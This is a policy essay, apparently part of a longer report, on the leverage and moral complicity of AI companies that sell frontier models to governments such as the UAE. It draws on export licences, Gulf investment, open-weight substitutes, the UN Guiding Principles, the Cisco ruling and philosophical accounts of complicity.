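On paper, OpenAI's limits abroad are broader than those it published for the Pentagon. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) covers every OpenAI deployment, including those under OpenAI for Countries. It rules out letting the models enable persecution or mass surveillance of anyone, whereas the Pentagon terms protect only Americans. It also rules out manipulation and uses that erode participation in civic life.

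But these are OpenAI's promises about its own models. The document includes no penalty for a government that breaks them, so they fall short of conditionality. Their effect depends on whether the models refuse and whether OpenAI is willing and able to check how governments use them.

A second set of promises covers only products that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. OpenAI may adapt ChatGPT's language or tone to a country, but not the balance of facts. If local law forces OpenAI to remove something, ChatGPT must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why.

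On the day OpenAI published these rules, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the company was working on a separate version for the Emirati government. It would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict content. One person who worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow the monarchy's political line. That would break the promise about balance in a consumer product, but apparently not in a chatbot supplied only to officials, which the promise doesn't cover. The details were still undecided in February.

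The firmest conditions protect OpenAI itself. In a May 2025 security paper, OpenAI says that nobody may access its models without its approval, and that it will review each new model before deployment because some may be too risky for certain locations. The paper sets no rules for what a partner government may do with the system. Its conditions still indirectly strengthen OpenAI's leverage, because a government that obtained the model weights could keep running the model after OpenAI cut off access.

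### The companies' case for selling

OpenAI's main argument for these sales is that if American companies stay away, governments will build on Chinese systems and adopt the habits that come with them. Maginative's *OpenAI Launches Global Initiative to Spread 'Democratic AI' Infrastructure* quotes OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, as saying the world will have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI.

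The UAE is an odd first partner for this project. OpenAI counts "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control" among its examples of democratic principles. The UAE is a federation of hereditary monarchies with no political parties, and G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is its national security adviser and the president's brother. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) notes that people disagree, in America and elsewhere, about what "democratic AI" means, but a chatbot tuned to a monarchy's political line seems unlikely to fit any definition.

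A stronger argument for selling is that Emiratis are better off with a product that admits when it has left something out than with one that hides it. Albergotti adds that governments will find AI models harder to control than social media, partly because users can trick them into dropping their restrictions. Both points concern ordinary users, and neither would protect them from a security service that uses a capable model to search its own files.

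The argument that a Chinese company would step in is also weaker in the UAE than elsewhere, because the Emirati government has agreed to cut its AI ties with China. If OpenAI refused to sell there, its most likely replacement would be another American company. That might still be worse if the other company had looser rules, but OpenAI would then have to show that its own rules affect how the government uses its systems.

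No public evidence shows that OpenAI, Microsoft or any other AI company has changed a foreign government's conduct by supplying it with frontier models. No government is known to have dropped a surveillance programme or relaxed a speech law to keep access, and OpenAI is not known to have threatened to leave the UAE over how its models were used. The deals are recent, and companies may win concessions privately. A published count of the government requests OpenAI has refused in the UAE, with some account of what officials did next, would provide some initial evidence of whether the company has leverage.

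### Chip licences and Washington's leverage

The US government, by contrast, has changed the UAE's conduct. Fortune (2023) reported in December 2023 that G42 would drop its Chinese hardware suppliers, after the Biden administration had flagged its Chinese ties as a security risk. "We cannot work with both sides," said its chief executive, Peng Xiao. The UAE government later agreed to cut AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other technology, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

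The US government's main tool is the export licence. Nvidia needs one to ship its most advanced chips to the Gulf, and the Commerce Department can attach conditions on who may use the chips and where they may go. If the buyer breaks a condition, the department can refuse the next licence and penalise American companies that took part. The UAE campus also depends on an agreement between the two governments, described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

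A licence could in principle forbid a particular use, such as tracking dissidents, even when the AI company's contract does not. The department normally keeps licences confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether any contain such a ban. The publicly known demands relate to China and to investment in the United States.

This leverage belongs to the American government, and a company can only borrow it. OpenAI could tell Abu Dhabi that a licence requires it to refuse a request, much as the American ambassador could tell South Korea that Congress would block the reactor money. That would make the refusal more believable, but only on matters Washington has written into the licence, and Washington can drop a condition without asking the company.

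The two cases differ in s, the share of the loss that substitutes recover. As before, p and q are 0.9, L is 40 and G is 10. If OpenAI alone leaves, the UAE can turn to other American companies and might recover 80 percent of the loss. The expected loss from a breach is then 6.5, which is below G, so the limit fails. If Washington stops all American AI, the UAE might recover only half. The expected loss is then 16.2, which is above G, so the limit holds.

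These figures assume that Washington would follow through, and it has good reasons not to. The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. It hosts American troops at Al Dhafra Air Base, near the Stargate site, and Iran has attacked the base during the war that began in February 2026. Iranian strikes also damaged two Amazon data centres in the country. If the Emirati government thinks these ties lower q to 0.3, the expected cost falls to 5.4, less than OpenAI's threat alone would produce at full strength. Washington was in a similar position with Pakistan in the 1980s.

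The war has also made it harder to predict how these data centres will be used. Reuters' sources said in September that officials planned to spread the later phases of the campus around the country and were considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. OpenAI has announced uses in food permitting and schools, but the same infrastructure could also serve the military.

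### Money from the customer

An AI company that takes investment from a government customer has more to lose in a dispute with that government. Dario Amodei described the problem in a message to Anthropic's staff that leaked in July 2025. Anthropic had refused Saudi investment in 2024 on national security grounds, and Amodei had written that year that democracies must set the terms for powerful AI. But he now wanted investment from the UAE and Qatar. He wrote that the region had "easily $100B or more" to invest and that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it.

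The Decoder's *Anthropic’s CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes the CEO as saying that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" is a difficult principle to run a business on. His safeguard was to keep the investments "purely financial" and narrow, so that investors would gain no leverage over the company.

*Anthropic Opens Door to Gulf Investment* (Kurko, 2025) reports that Amodei also saw the weakness in this. In his view, an investor who might join the next funding round has "some soft power" even without a vote, and he feared that the largest sums might be hard to get without agreeing to other things. He called the situation a race to the bottom, in which each company gains by getting closer to Gulf governments than its rivals. One company's refusal does little while the others accept, which is the substitution problem from the supplier's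 side.

OpenAI's current fundraising shows how a foreign government could gain leverage over an AI company through investment. *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in October that Emirati funds, including the investment company MGX, might together put up to $10 billion into a $30 billion round. At a valuation of $1.4 trillion before the new money, that would buy about 0.7 percent of OpenAI, which is too little for control. But it would be a third of the round, and OpenAI would not want to lose it during a dispute.

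Sheikh Tahnoon, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs both G42, OpenAI's data centre partner, and MGX, one of its investors. If OpenAI objected to how Emirati security agencies used its models, it would be in dispute with his government. The Pentagon can threaten to exclude an AI company from contracts, but it has no comparable financial stake in the company.

How much this matters depends on how badly the company needs the money. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March, so it could probably find another $10 billion. Anthropic is better placed than in 2025 because it is now a listed company and can raise money from many investors. Fortune (2026) lists sovereign funds from Singapore, Qatar and Abu Dhabi among its backers, and *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that MGX did well from the November listing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz,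 2026) finds that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing. It had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, about six times as much, so it may need large investors again.

There is no published evidence that a Gulf investor has asked either company to change its usage rules. Any such request would probably have been private, and the kind of soft power Amodei described may work without one.

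### Leaving for an open model

A government that falls out with OpenAI could turn to an open-weight model. The best open models, many of them Chinese, were some months behind the best closed ones in late 2026. A government that switched would therefore lose roughly those months of progress, and would have to adapt the model and find people to run it.

How much a government loses by switching to an older model depends heavily on the task. An older model can probably compare a food import form with the regulations about as well as a new one, so threatening to withdraw OpenAI's model from that work would give the company little leverage. Being a few months behind would matter much more to a state that wants to find software flaws before its enemies do.

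The UAE has spent years developing its own Arabic-language models. In *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, the analyst Amrani (2026) asks why it does not rely on those, even if they are less advanced. The government probably values the extra capability, which is some evidence that it depends on American suppliers. It may also want the political relationship that comes with the purchase, which a home-grown chatbot would not provide.

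The UAE has an additional reason to avoid Chinese models. It promised to cut AI ties with China, and although that promise may not cover downloading a free model, officials who want more Nvidia chips would hesitate to risk breaking it. American and European open models don't carry this risk. The UAE could also keep a Chinese model in reserve without announcing it, and outsiders would struggle to find out.

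A government that replaced ChatGPT with an open model would still need advanced chips, and for most countries outside China the best ones come from American companies under American licences. Open weights therefore weaken OpenAI's leverage much more than Washington's. Washington's leverage also shrinks once the chips arrive, because they keep working without a new licence, but it can still withhold the next generation of chips and the American operators who run the site.

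## When supplying without control becomes complicity

Once a government holds its own copy of a model, the company that supplied it may have no way to control how it is used, but may still share responsibility for what the government does with it. Lawyers and philosophers have several tests for this kind of complicity, which differ in how much the helper must know and how much its help must matter.

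### What the United Nations expects of companies

The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011) are the usual starting point. They are not law, but many large technology companies have promised to follow them. John Ruggie (2016), the political scientist who wrote them, later explained that a company can cause a harm, contribute to it, or be linked to it without contributing, and that its responsibility differs in each case.

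A company that causes a harm should stop. A company that contributes to a harm should end its contribution and use its leverage to reduce any remaining harm. A company that is only linked to a harm, for example through a customer, should still use any leverage it has. What else it should do depends on how severe the abuse is, how much the company needs the relationship, and whether ending it would itself hurt people.

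Suppose a police force is rounding up members of a religious minority. A company that tunes a model to pick them out of camera footage contributes to the arrests, while one whose word processor the officers use to type reports is only linked to them. *Taking Action to Address Human Rights Risks Related to End-Use*, from the UN human rights office's B-Tech project, confirms that a technology company can contribute to harm that others do with its product. Microsoft's engineers helped Unit 8200 build its own area within Azure, which looks more like contribution than selling Word does.

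Under the Principles, leverage is "the ability to effect change in the wrongful practices" of whoever causes the harm. A company might use it by persuading or training its customer, as well as by withholding supply. A company that lacks leverage should try to gain some, for example by offering incentives or acting together with other companies. Joint action would matter a great deal in AI, because the Pentagon signed up other suppliers when Anthropic refused a use, but would struggle to find a supplier if they all refused the same one.

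If a company still lacks enough leverage, it should consider ending the relationship, after assessing whether leaving would harm anyone. The Principles treat leaving as harder only when the relationship is "crucial", meaning that it provides something essential to the company's business with no reasonable alternative source. A government contract that brings in a small share of a company's revenue would not qualify. Even in a crucial relationship, the more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change. If it stays, it should be able to show its continuing efforts and accept the legal, financial and reputational consequences.

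A lack of leverage doesn't excuse a company, because under the Principles it is a reason to consider leaving. A company that justifies staying by claiming to have influence should be able to show that the influence works. The Principles ask companies to track the results of their efforts with suitable indicators, and to report formally when their business carries a risk of severe abuse.

These expectations also apply when the customer is a military. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Responsible business conduct in the arms sector* applies them to arms makers, using the air war in Yemen as an example. A draft paper, *Business & Human Rights in the Arms Trade* (2026), extends them to cloud companies that support militaries and AI companies whose systems inform targeting. The paper found no arms company that had met its responsibilities. That suggests the Principles have had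 little effect on the industry, whose customers are governments that can both approve a sale and classify its details.

### The law on helping others do wrong

Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, which Nolte and Aust quote, a state is responsible for helping another state break international law if it knows the circumstances of the wrongful act and the act would also be wrongful if the helper committed it. According to the Nuhanovic Foundation's *Article 16 Draft Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, the official commentary adds that the helper must intend the wrongful act to happen. The help must contribute significantly to the act but need not be essential.

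Tests of knowledge and intention can give opposite answers. A state that sells bombs to an ally may know that the ally will drop some of them unlawfully and wish it wouldn't. The seller may be responsible under the article's text, but probably isn't under the commentary. *Aiding and Assisting* (Moynihan, 2016) lists cases that have raised such questions, including states that opened their airspace for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and states accused of helping with American drone strikes in Yemen and Pakistan.

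Article 16 doesn't bind companies, but it could apply to the governments that license their exports. If the US government approved chip exports to a foreign security service knowing the service would use them to persecute people, its own responsibility would be in question.

For individuals, and in some countries for companies, the closest equivalent is the crime of aiding and abetting. The standards compare like this:

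| Standard | Whom it covers | What the helper must know or want | How much the help must matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 16 | States | Knowledge; the commentary adds intention | Significantly, though it need not be essential |
| *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023) | "International persons", such as states | It knew or should have known | It contributes to a shared injury |
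| International criminal law on aiding and abetting | Mainly individuals | Knowledge, in most of the case law | It has a substantial effect on the crime |
| UN Guiding Principles | All companies | No fixed test, but the company should investigate | Contributing and being linked carry different duties |

The phrase "should have known" matters most to AI companies because it covers a supplier that had strong reason to suspect abuse and avoided finding out.

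### The Cisco ruling

A lawsuit against the American network company Cisco tested whether foreign victims can sue a technology supplier in American courts. Practitioners of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that the Chinese government banned in 1999, sued in 2011. They alleged that Cisco had helped build Golden Shield, an internet surveillance system that Chinese officials used to identify, arrest and torture them.

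Judges had to assume the allegations were true at this stage, and no court has decided whether they are. According to the complaint, Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build the system, and Cisco won contracts after promising to tailor it to the campaign against Falun Gong. The complaint also says Cisco's engineers in California then kept supporting, upgrading and expanding the system. If this is right, Cisco knew what the system was for and could not easily plead ignorance. It was also in a strong position to object, because the Chinese government depended on its help.

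On 23 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the company in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). The plaintiffs had relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in federal court over violations of international law. The court held, by six votes to three, that only Congress, not judges, may create new grounds for such lawsuits. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 lets victims sue those who subject them to torture, but not those who aid the torturers. Only Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented on both points.

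The official list of questions shows that the justices had declined to consider whether aiding and abetting requires only knowledge or whether the helper must share the wrongdoer's purpose. That dispute remains open, but it no longer matters for lawsuits under these two laws. The ruling also does not protect American companies from foreign courts and regulators, such as the Dutch and Irish authorities that have received complaints about Microsoft's work for Israel.

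The ruling may also have reduced companies' leverage. South Korea believed American threats partly because Congress could block the reactor money whatever the president wanted. Similarly, a company could once tell a foreign police ministry that American courts might punish the company for helping with a crackdown. Few plaintiffs won such cases, but some got multimillion-dollar settlements, so the warning was believable. Companies now have one less outside reason to give when they refuse.

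### Degrees of complicity

The law mostly asks whether a helper is liable or not. Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, ask how much blame the helper deserves. Chiara Lepora is a doctor who has worked in humanitarian aid, where agencies often have to decide whether to cooperate with armed groups to reach the people they control. Robert Goodin is a political philosopher. In their account, blame depends on four things:

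- how bad the main wrong is
- how responsible the helper is for its own act, which depends on whether it acted voluntarily, knew that it was contributing and knew that the main act was wrong
- how much it contributed, which depends on factors such as how close its act was to the wrong and whether it could undo the act
- how far it shared the wrongdoer's purposes

Lepora and Goodin think that a helper can deserve blame without sharing the wrongdoer's purposes, because contributing knowingly is enough. An AI company that knowingly supplies a surveillance programme it dislikes is less complicit than one that promotes the programme, but it is still complicit.

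One factor is centrality. Lepora and Goodin consider every way the wrong might happen, weight each by its probability, and take the share in which the helper's contribution is essential. Suppose an agency wants to compile files on a protest movement. There is a 50 percent chance that it will use Company A's model, a 30 percent chance that it will use a rival's, and a 20 percent chance that it will write its own software. The centrality of Company A's contribution is 0.5. If more rivals enter the market and the chance that the agency uses Company A's model falls to 25 percent, its centrality halves. It stays above zero even if the agency would certainly compile the files without Company A.

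Philosophers call this blame *pro tanto*, meaning that it counts against the act but other considerations can outweigh it. An aid agency may be right to pay a militia's road toll if the food reaches starving people, even though the militia spends the money on bullets. A company could likewise be complicit in some abuses and still be right to supply the government if its presence prevents worse ones, but it would need evidence that its presence does so.

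### "Someone worse would supply it"

The usual defence of a sale is that a less careful rival would otherwise take the contract, so refusing would change nothing or make things worse. Jonathan Glover (1975) examined the general form of this argument in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He noted that most people don't take it very seriously in particular cases, but that anyone who judges acts entirely by their consequences will find it very hard to contest. If the victims fare the same either way, it isn't obvious what refusing achieves.

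Glover's best-known example concerns a related excuse, that one person's share of a harm is too small to matter. In the version in Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a hundred bandits raid a village at lunchtime, and each takes one villager's bowl of a hundred beans. On the next raid, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from anyone. Under Glover's principle of divisibility, each bandit is still responsible for a hundredth of the harm.

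The principle works well against a company that supplies one small part of a large surveillance system. It doesn't answer the replacement claim, because the number of beans stolen stays the same if another bandit replaces one who stays at home. Critics have mostly answered that claim in two other ways. Some deny that replacement excuses anything. As Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* points out, almost any torturer in a repressive state could have said that someone else would do the job. This reply is strong against the torturer, who does wrong directly, but weaker against a supplier of general-purpose software, whose act may be wrong only because of its consequences.

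Others deny that the victims fare the same either way. Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls the politicians' version the inconsequence argument and contends that arms sales to oppressive regimes often do make the victims worse off. He thinks part of the harm is what a sale expresses about them. This applies less clearly to an office chatbot than to a shipment of rifles, but a company that publicly celebrates a partnership with a security service also sends a message to that service's victims.

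Whether replacing one supplier with another makes a difference depends partly on how much abuse each would prevent. In an invented example, an agency would run 100 abusive searches with an unrestricted model. Company A's limits would stop 30 of them, and a rival's would stop 10.

| If Company A refuses, the chance that the rival steps in | Expected abusive searches if A refuses | Abusive searches if A supplies | Effect of A's supplying |
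|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 70 | 20 fewer |
| 80% | 72 | 70 | 2 fewer |
| 70% | 63 | 70 | 7 more |

The defence works only if replacement is very likely and Company A's limits stop more abuse than its rival's. If its limits were no better, supplying the system would lead to 90 searches, compared with an expected 72 if it refused and had an 80 percent chance of being replaced. A supplier without control therefore can't use this defence, however careless its rivals are, unless it can show some other benefit from its presence.

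Replacement is also often slower or worse than the argument assumes. In October 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) found it still unclear whether the Pentagon had an adequate replacement for Claude, although other companies had signed. A delay of several months can matter a great deal to the people a programme would have targeted during that time.

The argument also reinforces itself, because each company points to the others and each sale makes it truer that a refusal would be pointless. Glover considered the worry that people would use such reasoning to rationalise terrible behaviour, and the odd remedy of keeping it secret from all but a few. AI companies use it in public, so their competitors can use it too.

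### Should a company have a veto over an elected government?

Some people object to supplier limits because they worry more about companies stopping a government from doing what voters have authorised than about companies helping it do wrong.

The strongest version of the objection appeals to democracy. Elected officials decide when to use force or gather intelligence, within laws passed by an elected legislature, and voters can remove them. The head of an AI company is unelected and answers mainly to investors. When only a few companies make the best models, a restriction they share works like a law passed without a debate or a vote. Even if the present restrictions seem sensible, the power to impose them passes to whoever runs the company next. Anyone who admires Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon should also consider that Musk personally decided whether Ukraine could attack a Russian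 fleet.

The Pentagon's Emil Michael made a version of this objection when he said that no one company should control "the rules and the policies of the United States military". O'Neill (2026), in *AFPI files amicus brief supporting government authority in Anthropic case*, adds that Anthropic chose to sell to the military and present itself as indispensable, so it could not decide when the country may use its technology for defence. The administration's allies aren't the only ones uneasy about this power. The Wire's *Why Pentagon's Blacklisting of Claude Exposes a Vacuum in International Humanitarian Law* finds it alarming that corporate safety teams now make some of the most consequential choices about war without a democratic mandate.

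One reply is that refusing to sell is not a veto, because the government can still buy another model, build its own or ask Congress for the power to compel supply. Judge Lin wrote in March that the department "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command (The Daily Beast, *Pentagon Hit With New Blow in Orwellian Court Battle*).

This reply works best when the government can easily switch suppliers, but then the company has little leverage. If a company could force the military to change its plans, it would be fair to say it had a veto.

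The reply also depends on timing. If a supplier states a condition before the sale, officials can plan around it or turn it down. They have no such choice when a service slows down during an air defence mission, as Ukraine's soldiers found in October. The objection is persuasive against a company that changes its service during an operation, but much weaker against published terms that both sides signed. Anthropic's two prohibitions were published terms, and the company had no means of switching Claude off.

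Another reply is that a use can be lawful without voters having approved it. Few people have voted on whether an agency may use AI to combine purchased location records into a picture of someone's life. Under the UN Principles, a company's responsibility exists "over and above compliance with national laws", so legality does not settle what a company should do. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use* argues that companies should rely on international human rights law because it is less malleable than corporate ethics. That would partly address the worry that companies act on private whims, since outsiders could check a refusal against a public standard. But the same Principles warn companies not to undermine states' ability to meet their own human rights obligations, which include protecting people from attack.

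In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026), EFF, an American digital rights group, opposes leaving these decisions either to companies or to the government's discretion. It argues that Congress has failed to pass laws protecting privacy, leaving people dependent on "the whims of private companies" and on contract talks behind closed doors. Legislation is in principle the best answer to the democratic objection, because it would bind every supplier and every agency, but this leaves open what a company should do while no such law exists.

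The objection also applies only where voters can hold the government to account. The UAE's rulers are unelected, so the objection gives an AI company no reason to defer to their idea of lawful use.

### Why control brings responsibility

A company gains leverage by seeing how a customer uses its product, placing staff with the customer and running the service itself. Each of these also gives it knowledge of what the customer is doing, which makes the company more responsible if it keeps supplying that customer.

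Suppose two companies supply the police in a country where strikes are illegal. Company A runs its model as a cloud service and has three engineers at police headquarters. Company B has installed its model on a closed network. Officers start using both models to match camera footage with payment records and list everyone who attended a strike. The police hold forty of them without charge.

Company A's engineers hear about the lists within two weeks, because officers ask for help with the matching. From then on the company knows it is contributing, and it can stop, so every further week of service is a contribution it chooses to make. Company B had no way to stop the officers, and it learns of the lists from a newspaper in November, after most of the harm is done.

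Let p again be the chance that a company sees an abuse and q the chance that it then acts, but here they are the actual chances, not the customer's estimates.

| Supplier | p | q | It sees the abuse and acts (p × q) | It sees the abuse and carries on (p × (1 − q)) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud service, firm company | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Cloud service, timid company | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
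| Closed network, timid company | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.08 |

A company's control over its system helps victims if the company is willing to use it. A company that can see abuse clearly but is reluctant to act is in the worst moral position, and its lawyers may advise it to monitor less. Running the system on a closed network would cut the company's chance of knowingly continuing to supply the government during the abuse from 72 percent to 8 percent, but it would also cut its chance of stopping the abuse, from 18 percent to 2 percent. A test of complicity based only on knowledge would therefore reward companies for avoiding evidence of abuse.

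Two things reduce this reward. Under a "should have known" standard, a company that arranges not to see can still be responsible if the warning signs were plain. Under the UN Principles, companies should assess risks as early as possible, including while drafting contracts. Company B could not watch the police in March, but it could have checked their record before handing over a model it could never take back. Lepora and Goodin's factors also support checking early, since a contribution that the helper can't reverse weighs more heavily.

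Military AI already raises this problem, because OpenAI's engineers can work in combat headquarters, where they may hear of abuses. *Anthropic’s line in the sand*, from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, argues that a system that helps to prioritise targets becomes part of the chain leading to military action, and that Anthropic should explain how the military used Claude in the Iran war. That is a reasonable request, but Anthropic may not know the answer. The company could more easily explain why it agreed to supply a system whose use it could not see, and what it would do if credible reports of abuse emerged.

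### Three kinds of supplier

A contractual supplier hands over the model and relies on written limits, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov. It usually knows little about particular uses. If it defends its limits even when doing so harms its interests, that is good evidence that it doesn't share the purposes they forbid. But building a version for national security users brings it closer to contributing than selling a standard product would. Most of its responsibility arises when it delivers the model and each time it supplies a new version. If credible reports of abuse appear, it should ask the customer for an explanation, as Paragon did in Italy, and stop supplying new versions if the customer refuses to give one.

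A cloud-hosted supplier, such as Microsoft with Azure, contributes for as long as the service runs. Because it can stop the service, it has less excuse than a contractual supplier for continuing after a credible warning. Privacy is a good reason not to read a customer's files, but it doesn't excuse ignoring warning signs in the company's own billing records. OpenAI's filters and cleared staff put it in a similar position at the Pentagon, if they work as the company describes.

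An open-weight supplier often has no relationship with the governments that download its model, and may never learn that they did. Its share of any one abuse is probably small, because anyone can get the same files or several similar models. But it can't recall the files, and under the principle of divisibility, small shares of many abuses add up. Its main decisions are therefore whether to release the model and what to test for beforehand. If it then sells installation or support to a security agency, it has a customer as other suppliers do, and what it learns from that work affects whether it is complicit.
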